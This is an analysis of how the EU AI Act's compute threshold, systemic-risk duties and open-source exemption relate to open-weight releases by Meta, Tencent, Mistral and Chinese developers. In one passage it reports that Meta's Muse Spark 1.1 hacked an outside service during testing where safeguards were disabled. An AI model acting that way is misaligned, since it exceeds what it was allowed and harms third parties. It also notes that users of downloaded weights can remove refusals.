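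A shortage of chips explains much of the pattern for the Chinese developers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and American export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022. Mixture-of-experts designs also reduce training compute. Qwen3-235B activates only 22 billion parameters per token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations. A dense model of the same size would have needed 5.1 × 10^25. Developers have good reason to save that much compute even without a European threshold.

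Alibaba and OpenAI both trained larger models and kept them closed. Legal deterrence would produce this pattern, but the economic games predict it even without any law. The law is an especially unlikely explanation for Alibaba's choice, because a company that hasn't published a training-data summary is unlikely to be sizing its models to fit the AI Act. OpenAI had the compute for a much larger open model, but it would have competed with GPT-5, OpenAI's main product.

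Open releases above the threshold did not stop when the duties began. xAI published the weights of Grok-2 in August 2025, about three weeks after the duties took effect. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 3.0 × 10^25 operations. Because the model had already been in service for a year, xAI may have until August 2027 to comply, so this release is weaker evidence that the duties don't deter open release than the release of a new model would be.

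### What a test for clustering would need

No published study appears to have tested whether open-weight models cluster below the threshold. Economists use a method called a bunching test for similar questions about tax. If a tax rises sharply at a certain income, they estimate how many people would earn amounts near it without the tax by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers further away. They then check whether more people than estimated report an income just below the line and fewer report one just above. A researcher could do the same with training runs, counting each large pre-training run once and ignoring the many models built on it.

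Part of the data exists in Epoch AI's database. DataHub hosts a copy, last updated in March 2026, with about 21,000 entries. Its fields include how Epoch AI estimated a model's compute and how much compute went into training after the initial run.

The main difficulty is that the compute estimates are imprecise. When a developer doesn't publish parameter and token counts, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, almost double the true figure, which wrongly put the model above the threshold. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they exceeded it. A researcher could keep only the models with published counts, but that would remove most of the closed models needed for comparison.

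The researcher would also need to know what the distribution would look like without the law. Epoch AI finds that many models use modest amounts of compute and a few use a great deal, so there should be more models below almost any threshold than above it. The researcher would therefore need to compare the distribution around 10^25 with older data, adjusted for the growth in training runs, and with placebo thresholds such as 3 × 10^24, where no duty begins. A cluster below 10^25 among both open and closed models would suggest that developers were avoiding the systemic-risk duties in general. A cluster only among open models, mainly from companies that do business in Europe, would be better evidence that losing the exemption mattered.

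There may also be too few models to detect an effect. Suppose developers made 20 open-weight training runs within a factor of two of the threshold, and that without the law about 10 would have been on each side. Chance alone would put 15 or more below the threshold about 2 per cent of the time, so a researcher would need a split of roughly 15 to 5 to be reasonably confident that the law had an effect. For that split to occur, developers would have to shrink half of the runs that would otherwise have crossed the threshold. If the compute estimates were off by a factor of two, almost any of the 20 runs could be counted on the wrong side.

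## Meta: from European exclusions to a closed frontier

Because so few open-weight models are near the threshold, one large developer's decisions can be more informative than a statistical test. Meta is the most useful example. Between July 2024 and October 2026, it released a very large open-weight model in Europe, denied Europeans the rights to others, and then kept the weights of its best model private everywhere. It also gave reasons, which can be compared with what it did.

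### The 2024 announcement

In July 2024, Meta said it would soon release a multimodal Llama model, which can handle images, audio and video as well as text, but not in the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta would withhold later multimodal models from the EU too. RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024) quotes Meta spokesperson Kate McLaughlin blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The model was to have an open licence, so the decision affected European companies that wanted to build on it as well as users of Meta's own apps.

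Meta's statement doesn't name a law. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, a DeepLearning.AI news item that draws on the Axios report, reports that Meta wanted to avoid charges, bans or fines under the EU's privacy laws. European regulators had said Meta might be breaking those laws by training models on data from Facebook and Instagram.

The AI Act explains the announcement less well, because its duties on models were more than a year away. Meta may still have had the Act in mind when it called Europe unpredictable, since the Commission didn't publish guidelines on these duties until a year later. But a company worried about the duties had a reason to release its models early and use the grace period rather than withhold them.

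### Whom the exclusion covers

Meta published multimodal weights with Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, but its licences denied some Europeans the right to use them. The exclusion is in an acceptable use policy, which is part of the Llama 3.2 licence. The Llama 4 version withholds the licence's rights to any multimodal model from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies whose principal place of business is there. The clause doesn't apply to text-only models, or to people who just use a product that contains a multimodal model.

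Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how the clause applies to companies that operate in several countries. The table applies the FAQ's answers to a software firm in Texas and to people and companies in Berlin.

| Who wants to use a multimodal Llama model | Does Meta allow it? |
|---|---|
| A person living in Berlin, for a private project | No |
| A start-up based in Berlin | No |
| The Texas firm | Yes |
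| The Texas firm's own developers in its Berlin office | Yes, for the firm's work |
| A separate Berlin company that the Texas firm owns | No, and it can't help to develop or distribute the product |
| A customer in Berlin who buys the Texas firm's product | Yes, as an end user |

This would be a poor way to avoid the AI Act, because Meta tells the Texas firm that it may sell its product in the EU and so hasn't clearly excluded the EU market. On the Commission's reading, Meta would be responsible for the model in Europe even though European start-ups couldn't use it. The Commission published that reading after both licences came out, so Meta couldn't have taken it into account when drafting them. Even so, a lawyer trying to keep the model off the European market probably wouldn't have allowed American firms to sell products that use it there.

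The clause isn't an obvious answer to privacy law either. If training on users' posts was illegal, the breach happened before anyone downloaded the weights, and a licence term couldn't undo it. Perhaps Meta's lawyers wanted no direct dealings with European licensees until the rules were clearer, or perhaps Meta wanted to pressure regulators. The clause denied the model to European start-ups and researchers, who were well placed to complain to their own governments, and it had almost no effect on Meta's American customers. Axios described the original announcement as setting up a showdown with EU regulators. The wording of the clause is compatible with both motives.

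Even without the clause, the Llama 3.2 licence would not have qualified for the AI Act's open-source exemption, because it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence.

### One company, one month, two decisions

The best evidence about the cause is that Meta released Llama 3.1, a text-only model family, in the EU in the same month as the announcement. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, is far above the compute threshold.

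Meta released its 405-billion-parameter model in Europe but withheld its multimodal models. That is what one would expect if the problem was privacy law, since GovAI found that models handling images, audio or video seem to have run into more regulatory obstacles than text models. The systemic-risk duties don't depend on whether a model can process images, so if Meta had been trying to avoid them, the 405-billion-parameter model would have been the obvious one to withhold.

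This comparison avoids several problems that affect counts across companies and countries. The developer, market, regulators and month are the same, and both decisions concern weights Meta meant to publish. Meta had an unusually high rate of delays and exclusions in Europe, but a general reluctance to release there can't explain why it treated these two kinds of model differently.

The comparison explains less clearly why privacy law would stop a model that handles images and video but not a text-only model. People post text on Facebook as well as photographs, so a text model trained on their posts could raise the same objection. The explanation works best if Meta depended more on its users' data for images and video than for text. That is plausible, but the public statements don't establish it.

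The release of Llama 3.1 also doesn't show that systemic-risk duties fail to deter open release. Meta had about three years before that model would have to comply, and it could expect the rules to change before then. A company willing to publish weights in 2024 under duties that begin to matter in 2027 might not publish the same weights if it had to comply on the day of release. The comparison is strong evidence that the AI Act didn't cause the multimodal exclusion, but much weaker evidence that the duties won't deter release once they apply.

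### The Muse releases of 2026

The duties did apply by the time Meta launched its next line of models, called Muse.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first, with a promise to publish them |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision on publishing them |
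| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open, under Meta's own licence |

Muse Spark was the kind of model that Meta had refused to bring to Europe two years earlier. It works with images, video and audio, and Meta trained it partly on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the AI Act requires, lists the date the model reached the EU market as "4/8/26", which in American order is 8 April, the day of the launch. For Muse Image, another closed model that draws on data from Meta's own services, Meta (2026) lists 7 July.

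After the AI Act's duties took effect, Meta brought to Europe a type of model it had previously withheld. If the duties had been the obstacle, the order should have been the reverse. Privacy law is the better explanation here too, because regulators had by then clarified how it applies to language models. But Muse Spark was closed, while the excluded Llama models had open weights, so the April launch can't show whether Meta would also release the weights of a multimodal model in Europe.

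Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer on 10 August, eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine model developers. The model has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. Constantin reports that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark.

On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay in favour of open models. According to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026), he argued that people would be worse off if a few individuals, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The policy proposals Chan describes concern American competition with China. Zuckerberg wanted the US and its allies to build energy capacity faster, and he defended distillation, which the Trump administration had promised to restrict when Chinese companies apply it to American models.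 *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (Reuters, 2026) adds that he called for lower American barriers to open models. Neither account gives European law as a reason for releasing Glimmer.

Meta also promised to make the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 available to outside developers. When it launched version 1.3 the following month, it still planned to publish the 1.2 weights but had not decided whether to publish the 1.3 weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said 1.3 was better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of any Chinese model at the time.

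### What happened to the 1.2 weights

The model that Meta published in October is version 1.2 with further training, although it has a different name and Constantin describes it as a different model that Meta released instead of 1.3. The Meta team that works on PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, announced the release in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta had added safety training to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the filters used in Meta's own services.

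Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, reached the same conclusion from outside. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) considered it much more likely that Meta had adjusted 1.2, lowering its score on an index of general performance by about one point, than that the safety training had damaged a newer model, as some observers suspected.

Meta therefore kept its August promise and arguably went slightly further. According to PyTorch's announcement, Muse Spark Open shares its base model (the result of the first, largest stage of training) with version 1.3, so outside developers have the foundation of 1.3 even though Meta hasn't published the finished model.

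Meta released the weights about ten weeks after the closed version of 1.2. The extra safety work may account for some of that time. Meta's preparations resemble what the systemic-risk duties would require before an open release. But *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta assessed the model under its own safety framework, and a careful developer would have done this work without a law.

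### The licence of Muse Spark Open

Meta says its new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use Muse Spark Open for free. Riley (2026) lists the main terms in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. A company that sells hosted access to the model needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

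Lambert gives a far higher revenue limit of $20 million a month across the company's whole business. He also objects that the terms extend to the model's outputs, so a developer can't be sure it may train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open. Which revenue limit is correct matters a great deal to a small hosting company, but either one disqualifies the licence from the AI Act's exemption. The ban on military use might be allowed as a safety-oriented term, but the licence would still not qualify.

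The licence doesn't appear to exclude Europe. Neither Riley nor Lambert mentions a territorial restriction, and Lambert goes through the terms looking for things to criticise. Meta's announcement also lists Nebius, a Dutch company, among the firms that host the model. But Nebius is large enough to need its own agreement with Meta, which could give it rights that an ordinary European developer lacks.

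Muse Spark Open accepts images, audio and text, the combination for which Meta excluded European developers from Llama models in 2024 and 2025. If the new model has no such exclusion, Meta released its weights to Europeans in October 2026, when the Commission could already impose fines. In that case, at least for this model, the duties didn't lead Meta to withhold the weights or restrict where people could use them.

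### Does the exemption reward the split?

Constantin interprets the October releases through the AI Act. Meta opened a weaker model and kept a stronger one closed, and Constantin argues that the EU designed its open-source exemption around this split. The releases do fit that design, since a company that wanted the exemption would open its smaller models.

But Muse Spark Open's revenue limit almost certainly disqualifies it. Meta therefore has at least the ordinary documentation duties for this model, just as it would if the weights were private.

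The model may also be too large for the exemption. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token, so its training would reach the threshold at

D = 10^25 / (6 × 4.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^13

or about 40 trillion tokens. In its summary for the original Muse Spark, Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, of images and video, and of audio. If Muse Spark Open has a similar base and passed through that data once, its training took at least 7.6 × 10^24 operations, about three-quarters of the threshold. Meta gives only lower limits, and the legal count includes more than this one pass, so the model could easily be on either side of the line.

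A qualifying licence would have reduced Meta's obligations very little in any case. Meta sells access to Muse Spark 1.3, which has the same base and so counts as the same model under the Commission's guidelines. It would need most of the documentation for the closed version anyway. Meta probably wouldn't benefit from the waiver of the requirement to appoint an EU representative, because it names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of Muse Spark.

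Muse Glimmer is much more likely to qualify for the exemption, and probably does. Its Apache 2.0 licence meets the Act's conditions, and a 30-billion-parameter model would need more than 55 trillion training tokens of its own to reach the threshold. The licence is also far more permissive than any Meta had given the Llama models discussed here.

Meta put Apache 2.0 on the model that could benefit from the exemption and commercial terms on the one that may have been too large for it. This difference is a reasonable argument for Constantin's reading as far as licences are concerned, but it isn't evidence that the exemption led Meta to publish weights it would otherwise have kept closed. Meta was publishing weights long before the exemption existed.

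Hosting revenue explains the difference in licences at least as well. People can run Glimmer on a personal computer, so few would pay a company to host it. Muse Spark Open needs far more hardware (Meta's demonstration used two Apple desktop machines with about a terabyte of memory between them), so most users will rent access from a hosting company. Lambert notes that developers of open models now set revenue limits so they can negotiate a share of what those companies earn. Moonshot put a similar condition on Kimi K3.

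The exemption doesn't give Meta a reason to keep Muse Wonder closed either. If the law influenced that decision, it did so through the systemic-risk duties, which would mean those duties discouraged open release.

### Why Wonder stayed closed

In October, Wang cited "both safety and capabilities" as reasons for generally not publishing the weights of Meta's most powerful models. Wang also said that Meta considers it important to keep releasing good open models over time, according to the fuller statement in *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. "Capabilities" could mean either that a stronger model is more dangerous in the wrong hands or that it is more valuable to the company that controls it.

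Meta had a concrete reason to worry about safety that year, because Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside service during testing. The Next Web puts most of the blame on a testing company that had left evaluation environments online with their safeguards disabled. It also reports that breaches through that company involved three laboratories within two weeks. Such an incident would make any developer more cautious about publishing weights, which can't be recalled, but it evidently didn't stop Meta from publishing a later version of the same model.

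Constantin finds Wang's position close to the opposite of Zuckerberg's statement five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because Meta did launch Muse Wonder, though as a closed model, and a company can object to rivals hiding their best systems while keeping its own weights private. The closed launch is still a retreat from Meta's practice in 2024, when it published the weights of its 405-billion-parameter Llama.

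The split makes commercial sense. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, which measures how well AI agents do office-type tasks, against 31.1 for the strongest American open-weight rival that Riley names. On the coding test Terminal-Bench, however, it scored 76.4, behind Kimi K3 at 85 and two other Chinese open models. Anyone who wanted a strong open model for coding could already download a better one, so Meta gave up few potential customers by publishing its own. It could also hope to win users, since according to Lambert, Western open models attract far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance.

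By contrast, Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and roughly level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. No open model offered the same quality, so by publishing the weights Meta would have given away something customers would pay for. The economic models predict that weaker AI models will be open and stronger ones closed even without regulation.

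Meta doesn't appear to have cited the AI Act for any of these decisions. Neither its announcement of Muse Spark Open nor Wang's reported explanation for keeping the strongest models closed mentions the Act or the EU. This is weak evidence about whether the exemption encouraged openness, because a company that opposes a law has no wish to credit it with doing so. It is stronger evidence against deterrence. Meta had publicly blamed European regulation in 2024, and it refused to sign the Code of Practice. If the Act had made it close its best model, saying so would have helped its case against the Act.

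Wang's safety reason could still overlap with a legal one, because losing control of a model makes publishing it riskier and also makes the systemic-risk duties harder to meet. A manager with both reasons in mind might well mention only safety.

The scope of Meta's decision is better evidence of its reasons than the wording. Meta withheld Wonder's weights from everyone, including Americans. If European duties had been the main obstacle, it could have published the weights elsewhere under a licence that excluded the EU. It had used such a clause for both Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, so it already had the legal text and knew how customers reacted. The model that Meta did publish also appears to have no European exclusion. Together, these facts suggest that Meta withheld Wonder's weights for reasons that apply everywhere, such as competition and misuse.

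## Tencent, Mistral and other developers outside the American group

If fear of European penalties shapes release decisions, developers that the EU can easily punish should be more cautious than those it can barely reach. This can't be tested on Meta alone, because Meta has always had a large business in Europe. Exposure to EU penalties varies more among developers outside the American group. Mistral has its headquarters in Paris, Tencent is based in China but sells cloud services in Europe, and DeepSeek seems to have little in Europe beyond an app and its downloadable files.

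### Tencent's exclusion of three markets

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, published several generations of models under licences that excluded Europeans, then dropped the exclusion for its main language model.

| Release | Model | What it produces | Excluded places |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | HunyuanVideo | Video | EU, UK, South Korea |
| January 2025 | Hunyuan3D 2.0 | 3D objects | EU, UK, South Korea |
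| September 2025 | HunyuanImage 3.0 | Images | EU, UK, South Korea |
| April 2026 | Hy3 preview | Text | At least the EU, judging by users' comments |
| July 2026 | Hy3 | Text | None (Apache 2.0 licence) |

In the licence for Hunyuan3D 2.0, Tencent (2025) forbids using or distributing the model or its outputs in the three excluded places. A studio in Tokyo could use the model to design a character but couldn't sell a game containing that character in Paris. Tencent claims no rights in the outputs, so the ban doesn't earn it any money. Tencent (2025) used the same terms for HunyuanImage 3.0, which came out eight weeks after the AI Act's duties took effect.

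Tencent's clause excludes Europe more thoroughly than Meta's, which let American firms sell products containing Meta's models to Europeans. It is the kind of clause a company would write if it wanted to stay off the European market, and it probably comes closer to the "clear and unequivocal" exclusion that the Commission looks for.

Tencent doesn't appear to have explained the clause publicly, and neither licence gives a reason. The choice of places is evidence against the AI Act being the main reason. The UK has no AI Act, and South Korea's parliament didn't pass its AI law until late December 2024, after HunyuanVideo came out. Both licences include an acceptable use policy, last modified on 5 November 2024, that forbids using the models outside the permitted territory. Tencent was therefore restricting its models by territory at least nine months before the EU's duties began.

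The type of model doesn't fit well either. Hunyuan3D 2.0 generates 3D objects, which puts it outside the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, so it probably had no duties under the Act's rules for models. Tencent's lawyers couldn't have known this in January 2025, six months before the Commission published that rule of thumb in its guidelines, and may have excluded Europe as a precaution. But Tencent kept the clause for HunyuanImage 3.0, two months after the guidelines came out.

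Privacy law is a more likely explanation, since the EU recognises British and South Korean data protection as adequate. But it also recognises Japan's, and Tencent didn't exclude Japan. Copyright may explain that difference, because Japanese law is unusually permissive about training AI on protected works, and the first three models in the table all generate media. This is guesswork, though, and Tencent didn't exclude the US, where AI developers face many copyright cases.

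### Why Tencent may have dropped the clause

European users noticed the change in July, and one thanked Tencent on Hy3's Hugging Face page for "listening to the feedback and removing the EU license blocks". The user attributed the change to feedback, but Tencent doesn't appear to have given its own explanation.

Tencent removed the exclusion a few weeks before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines under the AI Act took effect. If fear of the Act had been behind the exclusion, Tencent should have kept it, or added it, as that date approached. The EU's revision of the Act that summer didn't lighten the duties on models, so it doesn't explain the removal.

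Tencent did have a new commercial reason not to forbid European businesses to use its model, because it was looking for customers among them. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Tencent rolls out Hy3 internationally for enterprise AI* on 6 August that the company was selling access to Hy3 abroad through its cloud platform, an office assistant and a design tool, and named Europe among the regions where it works with customers. Hy3 had also topped the usage ranking on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, within a week of its launch.

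Selling access also made the clause less useful as legal protection, because it put the model on the EU market. Excluding Europeans from the download would then have annoyed developers without exempting the company from any duties.

The open-source exemption could have made the decision easier. Lagonsin gives Hy3's size as 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, so training would have needed about 79 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold:

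D = 10^25 / (6 × 2.1 × 10^10) ≈ 7.9 × 10^13

That is far more than any token count Alibaba or Meta has reported for text, so Hy3 is very probably in the ordinary tier. If so, its Apache 2.0 licence qualifies it for the full set of waivers. Tencent replaced a licence that failed the Act's conditions with one that meets them, just before failing them could become expensive.

But Tencent may not have planned the switch around the exemption. Exempt developers still have to publish a training-data summary, and in early August the AI Accountability Lab had found none from Tencent. If Tencent had been planning for the exemption, it would presumably have prepared one. Tencent had also already published the preview's weights, so the exemption at most changed the terms on which Europeans could use them.

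Some of Tencent's licences still contain the clause. In the same Hugging Face discussion, a user cited the licence of HY-MT1.5-7B, a small translation model, as an example of the old wording. The licences for Hunyuan3D 2.0 and HunyuanImage 3.0 also contain it. Tencent may not have got round to changing them. Still, a developer that excluded Europe to avoid the AI Act would keep the clause for its large general-purpose models and remove it for small, narrow ones, and Tencent has done the opposite.

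### Three weeks between Mistral's API and its weights

Mistral can't easily leave Europe, so if the duties deterred it, it would have to close or delay its models. Its most recent flagship, Mistral Large 4, is therefore a good test of whether the duties deter it. Mistral signed the Code of Practice in 2025 and launched the model in October 2026, describing it as its largest and most capable so far.

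The model was at first available only through a moderated API, starting on 6 October. Mistral planned to release the weights on 27 October, according to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026). It published them on 29 October.

Mistral gave two reasons for the interval. In its launch announcement, it said it was using the time to red-team the model (attack it to find weaknesses) with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities. These testers got the same model with less moderation and more cyber capabilities. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company also wanted to continue reinforcement learning before finalizing the model.

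The results support the second reason, since Mistral wouldn't have needed to improve the model if it had only been waiting for its lawyers. Between the preview and the release of the weights, Large 4's score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28 to 41 per cent. Mistral also found that the model refused slightly more malicious requests about hacking, up from 95 to about 97 per cent.

The safety testing is harder to separate from the law. The Code of Practice lists initially withholding a model's weights as an example of a safety measure, and Mistral did this. But Commey's analysis of release policies favoured early access for defenders for reasons unrelated to legal duties, and a company that sells a model for cyber defence benefits from having security firms try it first. The 23-day wait for the weights also applied to everyone, Americans as well as Europeans, so a count of regional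 delays would not include it.

Testing didn't remove the risk. According to Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), Mistral warned that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it planned to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Copies already downloaded won't get those improvements, and their users can remove the refusals.

Mistral's customers may want that freedom. Mistral argues that safety refusals in closed models block legitimate security work, and reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on one test of reproducing and patching software flaws because they refused the task. It offers open weights as a way for organisations to do such work under their own policies. Mistral is therefore promoting the developer's loss of control as a benefit, and that same loss should make the systemic-risk duties harder to meet. If those duties were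 going to stop a European company from publishing any model, this would have been a likely one.

### Is Large 4 above the threshold?

The release's value as evidence depends on whether those duties apply to Large 4. Mistral doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it treats the model as one with systemic risk, so outsiders have to estimate the model's training compute.

The model has about a trillion parameters. Cornelißen explains that 49 billion are active for each token, or 52 billion including the layers that convert text into numbers and back. The usual formula gives the number of training tokens that would take the model to 10^25 operations:

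| Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| 52 billion | 32 trillion |

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens more than a year earlier, so Mistral could easily have used this many. But Mistral doesn't publish the figure. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on what they disclose, quotes the company as saying it does not communicate on its training datasets.

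The hardware allows a second estimate. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen, who rounds the number to 4,000, puts the training time at roughly two months. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the maximum is

3,800 × 5.2 × 10^6 × 2.5 × 10^15 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25

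No developer reaches this maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Mistral would have crossed the threshold if it used about 20 per cent of the maximum. Large training runs often use 30 to 40 per cent, which would mean 1.5 to 2 × 10^25 operations. Mixture-of-experts models tend to be less efficient, and the two months may include interruptions, so the total could be below the threshold. But if Mistral used 8-bit precision for much of the training, the chips could have worked up to twice as fast, and the three extra weeks of reinforcement learning would add to the total.

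Large 4 is therefore more likely than not to be above the threshold. It also has no grace period, because Mistral trained it from scratch and released it after the Commission could impose fines. If the estimate is right, a European signatory of the Code published the weights of its strongest model while the systemic-risk duties fully applied. That would be the clearest evidence against a strong deterrent effect. The evidence would be weaker if Mistral crossed the threshold but persuaded the Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced, which is also possible.

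### A less open licence

Mistral's licence became more restrictive at the same time. Mistral had released Large 4's predecessor, Large 3, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. The new Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License is based on the permissive MIT licence, with one large exception for companies that sell access to models. According to Cornelißen, these companies and their affiliates need a separate agreement for any commercial use, whatever their revenue. Other companies can run the model internally or build it into a particular function of a product without such an agreement. The licence doesn't define "meaningful control over the inputs", so it is unclear whether the exception covers products that let customers write prompts freely.

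On the Commission's reading, this exception disqualifies Large 4 from the open-source exemption. The exemption could still explain both of Mistral's licences if Large 3 was below the threshold and Large 4 above it. Mistral would then have gained from a qualifying licence for Large 3 but not for Large 4, which it released on commercial terms. Large 3 had 41 billion active parameters and would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so it could have been below it.

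A simpler explanation is that hosting has become worth charging for. Between July and October 2026, Moonshot (Chinese), Meta (American) and Mistral (French) each published a flagship open-weight model with special terms for hosting companies. The three differ greatly in how much they have to fear from the Commission, but all of them want a share of hosting revenue.

Mistral had commercial reasons to publish the weights. It hopes customers will pay for independence from American and Chinese suppliers, which Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) calls European "sovereignty", and open weights are part of that offer. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) combines wider access to open models with plans for up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, so the company can give away weights and still sell the hardware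 to run them.

Mistral also had less to lose from releasing its weights than the leading closed developers. Cornelißen reports that Large 4 scored 26 points on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 32 for the open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, and 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Customers who wanted a strong general model could already download a better one. A European developer with a model as good as Gemini might choose differently, but no such developer exists, so this can't be tested.

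### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in Europe

The other large Chinese developers never adopted Tencent's exclusion for their main models. DeepSeek released R1 and V3.2 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released the Qwen3 family under Apache 2.0, neither of which has territorial limits. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has the hosting condition and, according to Cornelißen, requires a visible credit in very large products, but it apparently doesn't exclude Europe. DeepSeek and Moonshot offer Europeans the weights of their flagship models, while Alibaba has not released the weights of the larger Qwen3-Max anywhere.

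There is no public sign that any of the three has appointed an EU representative. DeepSeek probably doesn't need one, because V3.2 is probably well below the threshold and has an MIT licence. Moonshot needs one whether or not Kimi K3 is above the threshold. If it is above, the exemption isn't available, and if it is below, the hosting condition disqualifies the licence.

None of the three was on the Commission's list of signatories when the Code of Practice took effect in August 2025, and nothing suggests that they have joined since. Nothing suggests that they have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content either. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that about 190 organisations had signed that code by early August 2026. The signatories included Mistral, OpenAI and even Meta, but Lenovo is the only Chinese one the commentary identifies.

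Signing either code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. The threshold for the heaviest duties depends on compute, although Huxiu warns Chinese companies that these duties apply to models with more than about 70 billion parameters, open or not. DeepSeek's V3.2 has far more parameters than that, yet Epoch AI estimates its compute at less than half the threshold. A developer that believed the warning would overestimate its duties, but Chinese developers have continued to publish large models in Europe despite it.

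### Does weak enforcement blunt the deterrent?

These developers might not worry partly because the EU has trouble punishing them. CEPS accepts that the Act's systemic-risk rules formally cover foreign developers, but objects that a published file spreads through mirrors and file-sharing networks in many countries. A ban would have to be enforced against every copy, and a representative in Brussels or Dublin has no control over those copies. CEPS cites investigations of DeepSeek in 13 jurisdictions after January 2025 as a sign of how hard it is to enforce European rules abroad.

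If that is right, much of the deterrent disappears for these companies. A developer that expects no penalty has no reason to keep weights private or exclude Europe because of the duties. But the exemption also gives it little incentive to release weights, since it wasn't going to perform the duties anyway. The many Chinese open models available in Europe are then very weak evidence about either effect. They can't show that the duties are harmless to open release, because the duties may never have influenced these developers.

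CEPS's argument is mainly about safety, and it fits some Chinese companies better than others. The Commission can't recall released weights, but it can fine the developer. Tencent and Alibaba have cloud customers in Europe, so they have contracts and revenue to protect. DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less business there, so a fine might be hard to collect from them. Tencent nevertheless opened Hy3 to Europeans just as it was about to have more to lose.

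Customers could push developers to behave responsibly where regulators can't. In one scenario that CEPS considers, developers of open models gradually adopt more responsible practices because they want a good reputation and access to the European market. Huxiu makes a similar case to Chinese companies, arguing that Europe wants their models on condition that they comply with its rules. When US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026, European firms saw that an American supplier could be cut off overnight. Chinese weights on their own servers look safer from such a cutoff, and they are cheap. The Estonian company Floxy reportedly cut its costs by about 92 per cent by switching to DeepSeek-V3.

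Large customers can require documentation before they sign a contract. Siemens, which is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, is big enough to ask this of Alibaba. A small firm that downloads DeepSeek's weights has no contract with DeepSeek and no one to ask for documentation. So far, customers haven't waited for developers to comply. Huxiu describes European companies moving quickly to Chinese models, although the AI Accountability Lab had found almost no training-data summaries from Chinese developers.

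European companies also resell these models. Mistral, for example, hosts several GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.ai for its own customers (*Changelog*, 2026). The duties for those models generally stay with Z.ai, even though Mistral is paid for hosting them. Mistral could refuse to host a model without documentation, but it would lose business to a competitor that didn't require any.

CEPS wants to close this gap by putting duties on the platforms that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and by giving the AI Office the means to test models for dangerous capabilities itself. These duties on platforms might create a deterrent where none exists now. A platform that could be fined for hosting a non-compliant model would have reason to reject doubtful uploads, and it might also reject lawful ones from small developers because checking them costs money. Large developers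 could host their own files, so the smallest developers, which have the lightest duties today, could find it hardest to publish.

### Exposure and openness

The five companies can be ranked roughly by how easily the EU could penalise them.

| Developer | Home | Exposure to EU penalties | Weights of its flagship | Terms for Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | High: the company itself is in the EU | Published (Large 4) | Same as elsewhere |
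| Alibaba | China | Medium: cloud business and large industrial customers | Largest models kept closed | Open models have no territorial limits |
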